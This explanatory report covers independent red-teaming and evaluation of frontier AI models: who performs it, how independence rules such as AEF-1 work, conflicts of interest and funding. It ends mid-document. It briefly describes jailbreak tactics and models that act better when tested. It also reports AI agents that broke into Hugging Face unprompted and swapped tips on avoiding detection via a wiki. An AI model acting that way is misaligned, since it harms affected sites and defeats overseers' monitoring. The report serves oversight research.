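# Independent red-teaming of frontier AI models: who pays for it, who verifies it and how findings reach regulators

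## What third-party red-teaming of AI models is and who does it

In third-party red-teaming, people from outside an AI company deliberately attack its models to find dangerous abilities, weak safeguards and unintended behaviour. It is one form of outside assessment; other specialists measure what models can do or check whether a company's statements about safety are accurate. They assess frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers are the companies that train and release these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

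Developers also test their own models, usually with better access than any outsider has. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that internal testing isn't enough, because a developer's staff can't foresee every risk and may talk each other out of their doubts, and because the company that decides whether a model is safe to sell also wants to sell it.

The field is small. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* cites a count of a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide from Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies. The field's three main terms, evaluation, red-teaming and audit, overlap in everyday use but refer to different jobs.

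### Evaluation, red-teaming and audit

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The evaluator first decides what to measure, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions, then chooses the tasks, writes the prompts and sets the scoring rules before running the test. Much of the skill lies in elicitation, which means drawing out the best performance a model is capable of. A badly prompted model may fail at something it could do, and the evaluator will then understate the danger. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, distinguishes capability tests of this kind from propensity evaluations and human uplift studies. Propensity evaluations estimate how likely a model is to behave in a certain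 way. Human uplift studies compare people working with the model against people who have, for instance, only an internet search.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that measures what models can do in biology, recently evaluated OpenAI's Astra model before its release. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make the results of such evaluations informative outside the specific settings tested. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave better as a result.

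Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a model or its safeguards fail. The name comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy. An evaluator typically fixes the tasks in advance so that scores can be compared across models, whereas a red-teamer changes tactics depending on what works. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, prefers the term adversarial testing and describes the usual methods: jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), long conversations that gradually overcome a refusal, and forbidden requests in unfamiliar wording, such as an alternative notation for a chemical compound.

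Red-teamers can also target the systems around a model. An employee of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates* for March 2026. In October METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which a Redwood Research employee also took part. A successful attack proves that a flaw exists, but three weeks without one would have proved much less, because the outcome depends so heavily on who is attacking. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that the most dangerous attacks may only surface after release, when far more people are trying.

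An audit checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk comes close to one. METR (2025) examined the report's reasoning, assessed whether Anthropic had supplied adequate information, and found the redactions in the public version justified on balance. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance, where the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At the highest level, which they don't think anyone can reach yet, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

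Evaluators, red-teamers and auditors would each check a different part of a developer's claim that its model can't meaningfully help anyone build a biological weapon. An evaluator asks the model laboratory questions and scores the answers. A red-teamer tries to get past the safeguards and extract the help. An auditor examines whether those were the right questions, whether the developer ran its tests as described, and whether the conclusion follows from the results. A model could do well with the evaluator and the red-teamer even if the developer's written case for its safety was badly flawed, or do poorly with them even if the case was sound.

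### First, second and third parties

In first-party testing, the developer tests its own model. In second-party testing, a customer or partner of the developer tests it, mostly for its own purposes, as when a bank tries out a chatbot on its own paperwork before buying. A third party is an outside organisation that is not a customer or partner of the developer. Brundage and colleagues say that third parties may have the credibility that developers lack, but often don't have the developers' access and so can't see what they need to.

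Some evaluators are hard to classify. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's systems, and a rival has expertise but also a stake in the outcome. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a third-party evaluation partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. NPR pointed out that Accenture already had a separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. Under the definitions above, that arrangement makes Accenture a business partner and therefore a second party, although the announcement described the evaluation as third-party.

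### How a pre-release assessment runs

There is no standard procedure, though most assessments of an unreleased model go through roughly the same stages.

Third-party red-teaming commonly begins when a developer approaches an outside evaluator. The two then agree a contract that sets which risks the evaluator will examine, for how long, and what it may say afterwards. Brundage and colleagues found that developers write these contracts case by case and keep them confidential, so regulators and the public rarely see the terms. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems are capable of, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

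Evaluators' contracts include confidentiality terms. An unreleased model is a trade secret, and evaluators may also handle a version that would be dangerous to leak because it has fewer safeguards than the public one will. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants evaluators to show that they can protect such material before they receive it.

The developer then gives the evaluator access to a version of the model. This is usually through an API, which lets the evaluator's software send prompts and receive answers but not see how the model produces them. A few government institutes have had more access, including to internal documents and the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Safety training teaches a model to refuse some requests, and a refusal can hide what the model is able to do, so an evaluator may learn more about its dangerous abilities from a version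 with less of that training. Testing whether the safeguards work requires a version with them switched on.

The testing that follows is often rushed. SecureBio and OpenAI had agreed on five business days for the Astra evaluation. SecureBio narrowed the scope of its work and ended up with four, according to its disclosure under AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions of an independent evaluation. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, issued the standard in December 2025. AEF-1 suggests that at least 20 business days are often necessary.

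The evaluator writes up its findings and shows the developer a draft. The developer checks it for factual mistakes and secrets, and may ask for cuts. The developer may also revise its own report. In the 2025 sabotage review, both Anthropic's report and METR's assessment of it went through several revisions. An outsider can't normally tell whether such revisions corrected an error or softened a criticism. METR (2026) addressed this problem when it later reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, publishing the original and updated texts of its review with an appendix on the differences. Both of these were reviews of documents, but evaluators and developers exchange drafts in much the same way after a test of a model.

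The developer publishes a system card with the new model, a report that includes safety test results. The card may describe the outside evaluator's work in several pages or in one sentence. Brundage and colleagues found that some cards omitted the methods or didn't name the evaluators. Some evaluators also publish their own reports. METR published summaries of its work on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

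The last step is release, which is the developer's decision. Findings can still change the released model, as when testing by the British and American government institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before launch. But developers keep updating their models after release, often without inviting testers back, so an assessment describes only the version tested.

### Who the evaluators are

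Nonprofits do much of the best-known work. METR studies AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, and assesses whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Donations fund METR, which takes no money from AI companies but uses their models free of charge. SecureBio focuses on biology, and Redwood Research on loss of control. Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave. Its head of governance, Conrad Stosz, chairs the AI Evaluator Forum.

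Apollo Research became known for testing models for scheming, in which a model pursues its own goal while hiding it from the people in charge. The Frontier Model Forum cites Apollo and METR as outside groups with methods that developers don't typically use.

Among commercial firms, Vals AI scores models on professional work such as law and finance. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will evaluate Anthropic's models, test them adversarially and assess whether they behave as intended, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

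Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release, under agreements with the developers. Governments can also draw on knowledge that private bodies are not allowed to hold, which matters for classified subjects such as nuclear weapons. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments could do all the testing, because few can hire enough specialists or move as fast as the industry.

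Individuals also red-team models. Developers pay experts, such as virologists or professional hackers, to attack a model, and some run bug bounties, which pay a reward for each flaw that someone reports. Others do it unpaid. At the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas in August 2023, more than 2,000 people took turns trying to make chatbots misbehave. Individuals are good at finding failures, but they can rarely assess how the company behind the model is run.

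### What developers want from outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum gives three purposes for outside assessment. The first is confirmation, which means checking work the developer has already done. An assessor might rerun the developer's tests, preferably those with surprising results or scores just under a danger threshold. Or the assessor might review the design of the tests without running them, asking for example whether a hacking exercise measures real offensive skill or only the ability to solve puzzles. A review can also follow the whole argument from the test results to the decision to release. Reruns, however, require a nearly identical model and full records of the original test, and a model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. A review on paper shows how safeguards are supposed to work, but they may work differently in practice.

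The Forum uses "robustness" to mean testing the same safety claims with different methods, chosen by the outside assessor. Red-teaming and METR's test suites for autonomous research both fall into this category. If two groups using unrelated methods reach the same answer, it deserves more confidence than if only one group had reached it.

Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or staff it lacks, as when biosecurity specialists help design a test for the company's internal use. This is useful, but the Forum acknowledges that it has less to do with judging safety claims. A specialist who helped build the developer's test has not checked it, and a system card that mentions "external experts" may be referring only to this kind of help.

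The Forum represents the companies being tested, and its wording gives them discretion over outside testing. It says developers engage outsiders "where appropriate", at the times and depths the developers think most useful.

### Autumn 2026

Until recently, third-party red-teaming interested mainly specialists. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where programmers share AI models, without anyone telling them to. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that outside researchers later found, through their own efforts, that OpenAI had kept quiet about an earlier episode. Its agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki and used it to swap tips on avoiding detection.

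On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argued that the Hugging Face agents had done little damage only because they weren't more capable, and that every developer should act as if the incident had been its own. The first of his three proposed steps was for developers to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic immediately committed to doing so. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

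On 29 September President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the reports. The accord is voluntary and leaves open most of what would make outside evaluation meaningful. Business Standard noted in *US AI accord* that it sets up no common auditor and no single method of testing. In November Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he included testing, auditing and embedded evaluators among his principles for legislation.

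With so much left to each company, "independently tested" can describe very different arrangements. A reader who meets the phrase should ask:

- who chose the evaluator, since at Anthropic and OpenAI the company under review makes the choice;
- who paid, whether in fees, donations or free use of the models;
- what the evaluator saw, and for how many days;
- who, if anyone, checked the evaluator's own work;
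- who could publish, because some of Anthropic's evaluators need its approval first, while METR does not, according to Reuters;
- who was told, which might be the developer's safety team, its board, a regulator or the public.

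## What independence requires of an evaluator

An evaluator is independent when the company under review can't steer its work. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), independent evaluators choose their own methods, interpret the results themselves and report them without undue influence from the developer or anyone else who supplies the computing power, data and model access they depend on. They also need the means to run and repeat their tests, and some assurance that they can continue testing when the next model is released.

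A conflict of interest is an outside interest that could sway an evaluator's judgement. The Association for Information Systems' journal policy (AIS, 2026) distinguishes actual conflicts, which exist in the mind of the person affected, from perceived ones, which exist in the mind of an observer. Nobody can measure either objectively, so the policy relies on professional judgement. Both matter in AI testing because a biased evaluator may overlook a danger, and people won't be reassured by an evaluator they don't trust, even if that evaluator is unbiased.

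### The kinds of independence

Financial independence means that an evaluator's income doesn't depend on the developer or on the result. A university laboratory that chooses its own methods and has no other ties to the developer still has a reason to find the model safe if its fee doubles when the model passes. A flat fee is less of a problem because the laboratory receives it whatever it concludes, although it may still hope for another contract.

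Organisational independence depends on who owns and runs the evaluator. A developer might appoint half of an evaluator's board without paying for any tests or knowing anyone on the testing team. The board could still dismiss a director whose reports embarrassed the developer.

Personal independence concerns the individual evaluators' past jobs, job offers, shares, friendships and families. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR takes no money from Anthropic, but *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) pointed out that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job.

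Analytic independence is control over the assessment itself, which includes deciding what to test, how to score it and what the results mean. Kenya's AI safety institute had little of this control in a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, although it is a government body and not a developer's contractor. Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the UK led the exercise, including the main testing and analysis, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models. In twelve African evaluation projects they also studied, evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the computers, funding or model access never achieved more than partial independence.

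Finally, an evaluator can depend on future access. Developers decide who sees their unreleased models, so an evaluator that wants access to the next model may judge the current one too leniently. In a report that NPR quoted, METR acknowledged that its work with nonpublic models and its free use of otherwise expensive products give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with AI companies. This incentive wouldn't show up in METR's income. METR still chooses its own research methods.

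Adan and colleagues treat a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it runs, because the donor can't withdraw it at will. They treat free credits from a company as only partly under the evaluator's control. By that measure, METR's donations leave it more independent than its free use of models does.

### AEF-1's rules on conflicts and autonomy

The people who wrote the AEF-1 standard work for the kind of organisation it governs. They include Conrad Stosz of Transluce, Charles Foster of METR and Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). All three organisations were founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists the other founding members as RAND, the Collective Intelligence Project, Meridian Labs, the AI Verification and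 Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project. The European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI for the European Commission, has endorsed key provisions of AEF-1.

AEF-1 applies to each evaluation separately, so an organisation doesn't become permanently "AEF-1 independent". After each evaluation, the evaluator fills in a checklist about its access and resources, conflicts of interest, autonomy, methods and handling of sensitive information.

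The conflict rules bar the developer, which they call the "system provider," from controlling the evaluator. Section 2.2, as Bak-Coleman quotes it, requires the evaluator to be able to state: "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." An ordinary fee doesn't amount to control, so an evaluator can take a developer's money and still comply, as SecureBio does when it asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment. SecureBio says it meets the conflict rules partly by refusing any funding that depends on the results.

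Many other ties come under §2.4, which requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation." Under §2.4(3), the evaluator must disclose any equity stake that a competitor of the tested developer holds in it. Under §2.4(5), it must say whether anyone on the team "simultaneously work[s] for the system provider or its direct competitors". An evaluator that answers yes has complied with §2.4, and readers must decide how much the tie matters.

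The autonomy rules are stricter. As Adan and colleagues summarise them, the evaluator should control the evaluation's scope and methods and how the results are presented. Control over scope matters because a developer that couldn't change the report could still protect itself by excluding the most worrying subject from the evaluation. SecureBio applies these rules by keeping control over its methods, its analysis and the text of its public reports. Developers see a draft only to identify confidential business information.

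### Four evaluators' own policies

Evaluators add their own rules to the standard, and they disagree most about fees. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) defends charging the market rate, arguing that testing should grow into an established industry in which evaluators earn fair pay. METR believes independent funding helps keep its research accurate. Transluce hopes to become a sustainable business but also wants donations, so that it can put the public interest first when commercial incentives conflict with it.

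| | METR | Apollo Research | SecureBio | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | None from AI companies, but free use of their models | Generally the market rate; never dependent on the result | Costs from some companies, nothing from others; never dependent on the result | About a fifth of its funding is earned revenue |
| Donations | Main income; refuses gifts that frontier company employees make or direct | No separate grants or investments from organisations it tests or expects to test | No developer may gain financial control | Seeks them to support public-interest work |
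| Staff with a conflict | Reduces the conflict where possible, weighing bias against the skills it needs | Recuses anyone with a financial interest in the company | Has a separate conflict-of-interest policy | Has a separate independence policy |
| Editorial control | Chooses its own methods | Declines work that would misrepresent its results | Controls methods, analysis and public write-up | Used AEF-1 for its mental-health evaluation |
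| Disclosure | Reports any conflict that remains | Publishes selectively; every project starts at the tightest restriction | States its funding, or the lack of it, in every public report | Used AEF-1 for the same evaluation |

Apollo has strict rules about owning shares in developers but is relaxed about accepting fees from them. Its recusal rule concerns financial interests, so a close friendship with someone at the developer wouldn't trigger it. METR is also much stricter about money than about friendships. It bans gifts from employees of frontier companies, which is unusual in this field. AVERI, for example, has accepted donations from AI company insiders, according to The Decoder. METR's ban doesn't mention people who only own shares in frontier companies.

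*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) also quotes METR's test for deciding when a conflict of interest is serious. Staff write down the full details of the conflict and of what the person contributed to the assessment. They then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read all of it would trust the assessment materially less. The test usefully covers perceived conflicts as well as actual ones, but METR has to guess what the outsider would think.

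### The open letter on embedded evaluators

Six days after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026, the Forum published terms for them. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter calling on every frontier developer to let outsiders in, to examine its models, its practices and any serious incidents. The signatories set five conditions:

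1. Companies should use evaluators that are meaningfully independent, keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce their conflicts. At a minimum, frontier developers shouldn't own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no reward should depend on the findings.
2. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and encourage them to say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
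3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. Companies should limit confidentiality agreements, let evaluators speak to the board without a filter, and allow publication after brief and narrow redactions.
4. Companies shouldn't punish an evaluator for unflattering conclusions. The evaluator needs protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that it can count on after a bad report.
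5. Evaluators should get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk work, including private conversations with staff. Customers' data can be an exception.

More than 100 people had signed the letter when it came out, and Transluce's *Governance* page later put the number above 200. They include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientists Stuart Russell, Yejin Choi and Arvind Narayanan, and Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency. Miles Brundage of AVERI signed, as did the heads of Transluce, Vals AI, FAR.AI and Meridian Labs. Everyone signed in a personal capacity. Several signatories run organisations that could win this kind of work, so they have an interest in keeping the terms strict.

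The letter is stricter than AEF-1 in two ways. Its ban on ownership and governance applies to frontier developers in general, whereas §2.2 of AEF-1 mentions only the developer under review. It also rules out other significant business between the evaluator and the developer, and Accenture's work promoting Anthropic's tools appears to fall into that category. But the signatories can't enforce these conditions. They say such conditions need to become standard, codified and enforced, and that embedded evaluators should add to public transparency and wider research access, not replace them.

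### Bak-Coleman's criticism

Joe Bak-Coleman published the most detailed attack on the Forum's idea of independence in two blog posts, on 28 November and 3 December 2026. His first post describes how billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, how those charities set up and fund evaluators, and how staff move between all of them. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators were called "Cleaner Futures", and whether putting a nonprofit in the middle would remove the influence. He says he objects to the structure, whatever any individual did or intended.

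People involved in the Forum replied by pointing him to AEF-1. His second post responds to AEF-1, which he thinks ignores decades of work on conflicts of interest in medicine and other fields.

His simplest objection is about timing. Section 2.4(5) covers only people who work for the developer during the evaluation, so an evaluator who left last month, or has a job offer for next month, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals look further back. *PNAS*, for example, treats competing interests as relevant if they arose in the 48 months before submission. Bak-Coleman gives two examples besides the METR evaluator in talks with Anthropic. A METR researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on a report that covered OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't list his former job. A consultant to OpenAI who had contributed to the GPT-4o system card later co-wrote Transluce's evaluation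 of GPT-4o.

Bak-Coleman is right about the wording of §2.4(5). The general duty in §2.4 is broad enough to cover all three cases, but it leaves the evaluator to judge which conflicts are relevant. That worked for the job talks. His source for them is the disclosure section of METR's own assessment, where METR revealed the talks even though it recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. The former OpenAI employee's case shows what can happen without a specific question. Extending the question to cover the past several years would fix this with little burden, since people would only have to disclose their old jobs and could still do the work.

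Bak-Coleman also objects that §2.2 bars control by the tested developer but not by its rivals. An evaluator controlled by OpenAI could test Anthropic's models and still meet that clause. The wording supports him here too, although a rival's shareholding would have to be disclosed under §2.4(3). His example is Goodfire, which OpenAI announced as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman doesn't know whether Anthropic still has the stake or whether it ever came with any control, so the case shows only that the rule has a gap. The gap could distort findings in either direction. A rival gains from a harsh report on a competitor, but it might prefer a gentle one if it expects the competitor's evaluator to be gentle in return. Adding the first condition in the Forum's September letter to AEF-1 would close most of the gap. A minority shareholding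 might still be allowed, since it isn't ownership in the usual sense.

Personal ties are harder to write rules for. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves the company and then evaluates it. As he describes AEF-1, its rule on family covers direct equity held by a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant, and a sister is usually none of these. Ties to friends and former colleagues fall outside that rule, but would come under the general duty in §2.4 if the evaluator thought them relevant.

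In the report that NPR quoted, METR disclosed that some people directly involved in the project had close personal relationships with AI company staff. It also said that it worked out of Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some employees of AI labs. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, praises METR's candour but thinks the disclosure understates the problem. An accountant who had dated or lived with the people under audit would normally count as conflicted. Gyges argues that if the same standard applied to METR staff who deal with Anthropic, METR would probably have to withdraw altogether. But if only a few people have these ties, METR could take them off the project instead. The shared office affects everyone who works there, so METR would have to move to resolve that conflict.

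#### Donors who own shares

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 doesn't require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies. This argument holds only if donors have such stakes, their money reaches evaluators, and the stakes influence the findings.

There is good evidence for the first two, at least for some evaluators. Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder, supports Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that much of the funder's future giving depends on two AI companies listing their shares. In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass claimed that METR, too, ultimately relies on Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Bass also linked Moskovitz's Anthropic shares to Coefficient Giving. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog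 conflicted* reported the claim about METR without checking it. METR's public list of supporters names neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, but the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds.

Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in a foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said the shares didn't literally go to his organisation. These answers address the suspicion that somebody is getting rich, but not the subtler worry that a charity has more to give away when Anthropic's value rises, and that its grantees know this.

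It is much less clear whether that knowledge changes what evaluators write. Bass pointed to suspiciously positive safety reviews, but in May 2026 METR found that Anthropic's risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought the argument overlooked a possible substantial speed-up at an earlier stage. An evaluator trying to protect its donors' shares would be very unlikely to publish such criticism. This is only one review, though, and AEF-1 could require disclosure of large donors' holdings without proof that the holdings influence evaluations.

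#### The hope of being invited back

Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't stop developers from using future access as leverage over evaluators. The standard describes the conditions of one evaluation, and a developer can meet them all and then not invite the evaluator back. Gyges similarly argues that METR has no power over Anthropic that Anthropic couldn't take away. Adan and colleagues note that AEF-1 presupposes an evaluator that already has enough access to be worth assessing.

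METR's recent experience is encouraging because criticism evidently didn't end its relationship with Anthropic. Five months after METR's critical review, Anthropic began giving a METR team access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes METR's reviews of its risk reports as part of the background to the arrangement. But METR is the best-known evaluator in the field, and Anthropic had publicly promised a month earlier to bring in outsiders, so dropping METR would have been embarrassing. A small, little-known evaluator has no such protection. If a developer stopped inviting it, the public might never find out, so critics who lost access are very hard to count.

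### Sacks's objection

Bak-Coleman worries that evaluators are too close to AI companies to restrain them. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, distrusts outside testing for nearly the opposite reason. He thinks some AI companies want the restraint because it would hurt their competitors more.

In August 2026 he attacked a proposal for an AI body modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him calling it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He said that the body would report to the government and approve models before release, and that the delays would let China win. He also said that Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were behind it, and that it would probably lead to regulatory capture, in which regulated companies end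 up with rules that suit them.

Sacks has identified a problem that the five kinds of independence leave out. An evaluator with no ties to a large developer could still benefit it if the cost of testing kept smaller companies out of the market. However, his argument depends on the tests being compulsory and slow. METR and the other private evaluators can't delay a release, so the argument counts against a licensing body of the kind he described but has little force against the voluntary testing that exists now.

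### Whether strict rules would exclude the competent

Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, has worked in nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government. He told NPR that evaluators need expertise, and that people who have it will probably have crossed paths with the people they assess. The field has a few dozen organisations, so a rule against all personal ties might leave nobody who knew how to do the work. By its own criteria, Anthropic wants evaluators who have expertise in frontier models but hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. However, anyone who needs Anthropic's permission to see an unreleased model depends on it operationally to some extent.

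Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, pointed out to NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can evaluate models too, so the pool of evaluators extends beyond specialist firms. But a professor, like a firm, needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

Conflict-of-interest rules in other fields vary widely in strictness. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) bars anyone from evaluating a project if they have ever contributed to it or might get a future contract in the same area. The second restriction would work badly in AI because it would disqualify every evaluator that hoped to test the next model. Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, has used a sliding scale for staff who investigate grants. Depending on the case, they may have to disclose the conflict, bring in an independent reviewer or withdraw.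 The considerations include how intense the conflict is and, in line with Bloomfield's point, whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available.

A rule can also let people with a conflict of interest help with the work but not make the final judgment. Bak-Coleman notes that American heart specialists who write treatment guidelines may join a discussion despite a tie to a competing drug company, but can't vote on the recommendations that tie affects. Similarly, a former OpenAI engineer could help build tests for an OpenAI model while a colleague without the connection decided what the results meant. The team would keep the engineer's expertise and avoid much of the conflict. But it would have to be large enough to include such a colleague, which is difficult when the whole job lasts four days.

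Minor conflicts need watching too. *Scenario 6*, guidance from New Zealand's Office of the Auditor-General, warns that many minor conflicts can add up to a major one. In its example, a university is choosing a private laboratory as a partner. One adviser used to work for a candidate and still sees friends there, a manager already deals with many of the candidates, and a panel member has had early talks with some of them. Each could probably explain their own position, so a checklist that takes conflicts one at a time can miss the combined effect. An evaluator might likewise have a shared office, friends at the developer, a former employee on the team and free use of the models, and be able to give a reasonable explanation for each.

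Disclosure works best for a tie that has ended or one that readers can easily allow for. Most readers can decide for themselves what to make of a disclosure that one of a report's eight authors left OpenAI two years ago and has sold their shares. Disclosure also works well for a flat fee that covers costs, and for a donor's shareholdings if the evaluator has other donors and the disclosure is specific enough to be useful.

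Evaluation works badly when the evaluator stands to gain from a particular result. If an evaluator's fee depended on a good result, readers can't tell what the evaluator would otherwise have reported, and the only sensible response is to disregard the report. METR, Apollo and SecureBio would all refuse such a fee. It is also disqualifying if the tested developer owns the evaluator or if the assessors hold shares in the developer. A job negotiation in progress should be disqualifying too. METR disclosed one, which is more than AEF-1's employment question required, but a candidate for a job at Anthropic has an obvious reason to please Anthropic, and a team can usually remove one person without losing its only expert. The same applies to anyone who lives with a person whose work is under review.

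Neither exclusion nor disclosure does much about an evaluator's interest in future access. Nearly everyone who tests unreleased models hopes to be invited back, so excluding evaluators for that reason would leave very few, and disclosing the interest doesn't remove it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that developers have all the bargaining power. He wants laws that require third-party evaluation and specify how extensive it must be, so that a developer that disliked one evaluator's report would still have to let someone test its next model.

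## Who pays evaluators today

Developers pay for most publicly reported safety testing because they do most of it themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, maps every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The remaining 166 or so average roughly two per system card, and the same outside evaluators recur across developers.

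The researchers matched each evaluation to the organisation behind it, and that organisation to its funders. If a system card cited a hacking test by a nonprofit, for example, they linked the card to the nonprofit and the nonprofit to its donors. Some evaluators received money from the same developers they were helping to assess. Funding was more concentrated in a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources than chance alone would produce.

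Grants would be somewhat concentrated even if they were distributed by chance. If 100 grants were assigned at random among 50 funders, two or three funders would typically have five or more, and six or seven would have none. The actual grants are more concentrated than that. If one of the large funders changed its priorities, several evaluators could lose money in the same year, which would affect all the developers that rely on them. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, raised a related concern in September 2026. He welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

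The map shows only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it probably misses a lot. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with outside testers. One clause makes the terms of the agreement confidential, which would ordinarily cover the fee. Pooled funds also hide the original donors. METR, for example, thanks the funds of Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, but this doesn't show who paid into them.

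Because of these gaps, it's hard to say whether the map overstates or understates how much the field depends on a few sources of money. It overstates this if the missing funders are mostly small and scattered, and understates it if several pooled funds draw on the same few wealthy donors.

### Fees from the developer

OpenAI offers to pay every outside assessor it works with, though some decline. It says the payment can be money or help with the cost of using its models, and never depends on the results. OpenAI argues that outside testing needs to be well funded and sustainable, and Apollo Research makes a similar argument for charging the market rate.

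There are good reasons for evaluators to charge developers fees. The developer is usually far richer than any charity, and it created the risk that needs testing. An evaluator that can pay market salaries also has a better chance of keeping specialists whom the developers would like to hire. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asks its partners for at least what industry consultants would charge, so that it doesn't accidentally subsidise their work. It puts any profit back into its mission, mainly its public research.

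SecureBio asks some companies only to cover its costs, which gives it less financial incentive to win their next contract. But those costs include salaries, and a team that has grown to serve three developers may have to shrink if one of them leaves.

The bigger problem is that there are so few customers. Only six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026. An accounting firm with 200 clients can risk annoying one of them, but an evaluator with four equally large clients would lose a quarter of its fees if one left. That loss matters less when fees are a small part of the evaluator's budget. Transluce earns only about a fifth of its funding, so it could lose every paying client and still keep most of its income.

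OpenAI's contract excerpts suggest that evaluators can't easily find other buyers for the same work. Under these terms, an evaluator may reuse what it produces only for non-commercial research, publication and teaching. It couldn't sell its detailed findings to an insurer or a bank that was deciding whether to rely on the model, so the developer's fee may be all it earns from the work. OpenAI described the excerpts as illustrative, and its more recent agreements may differ.

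### Donations

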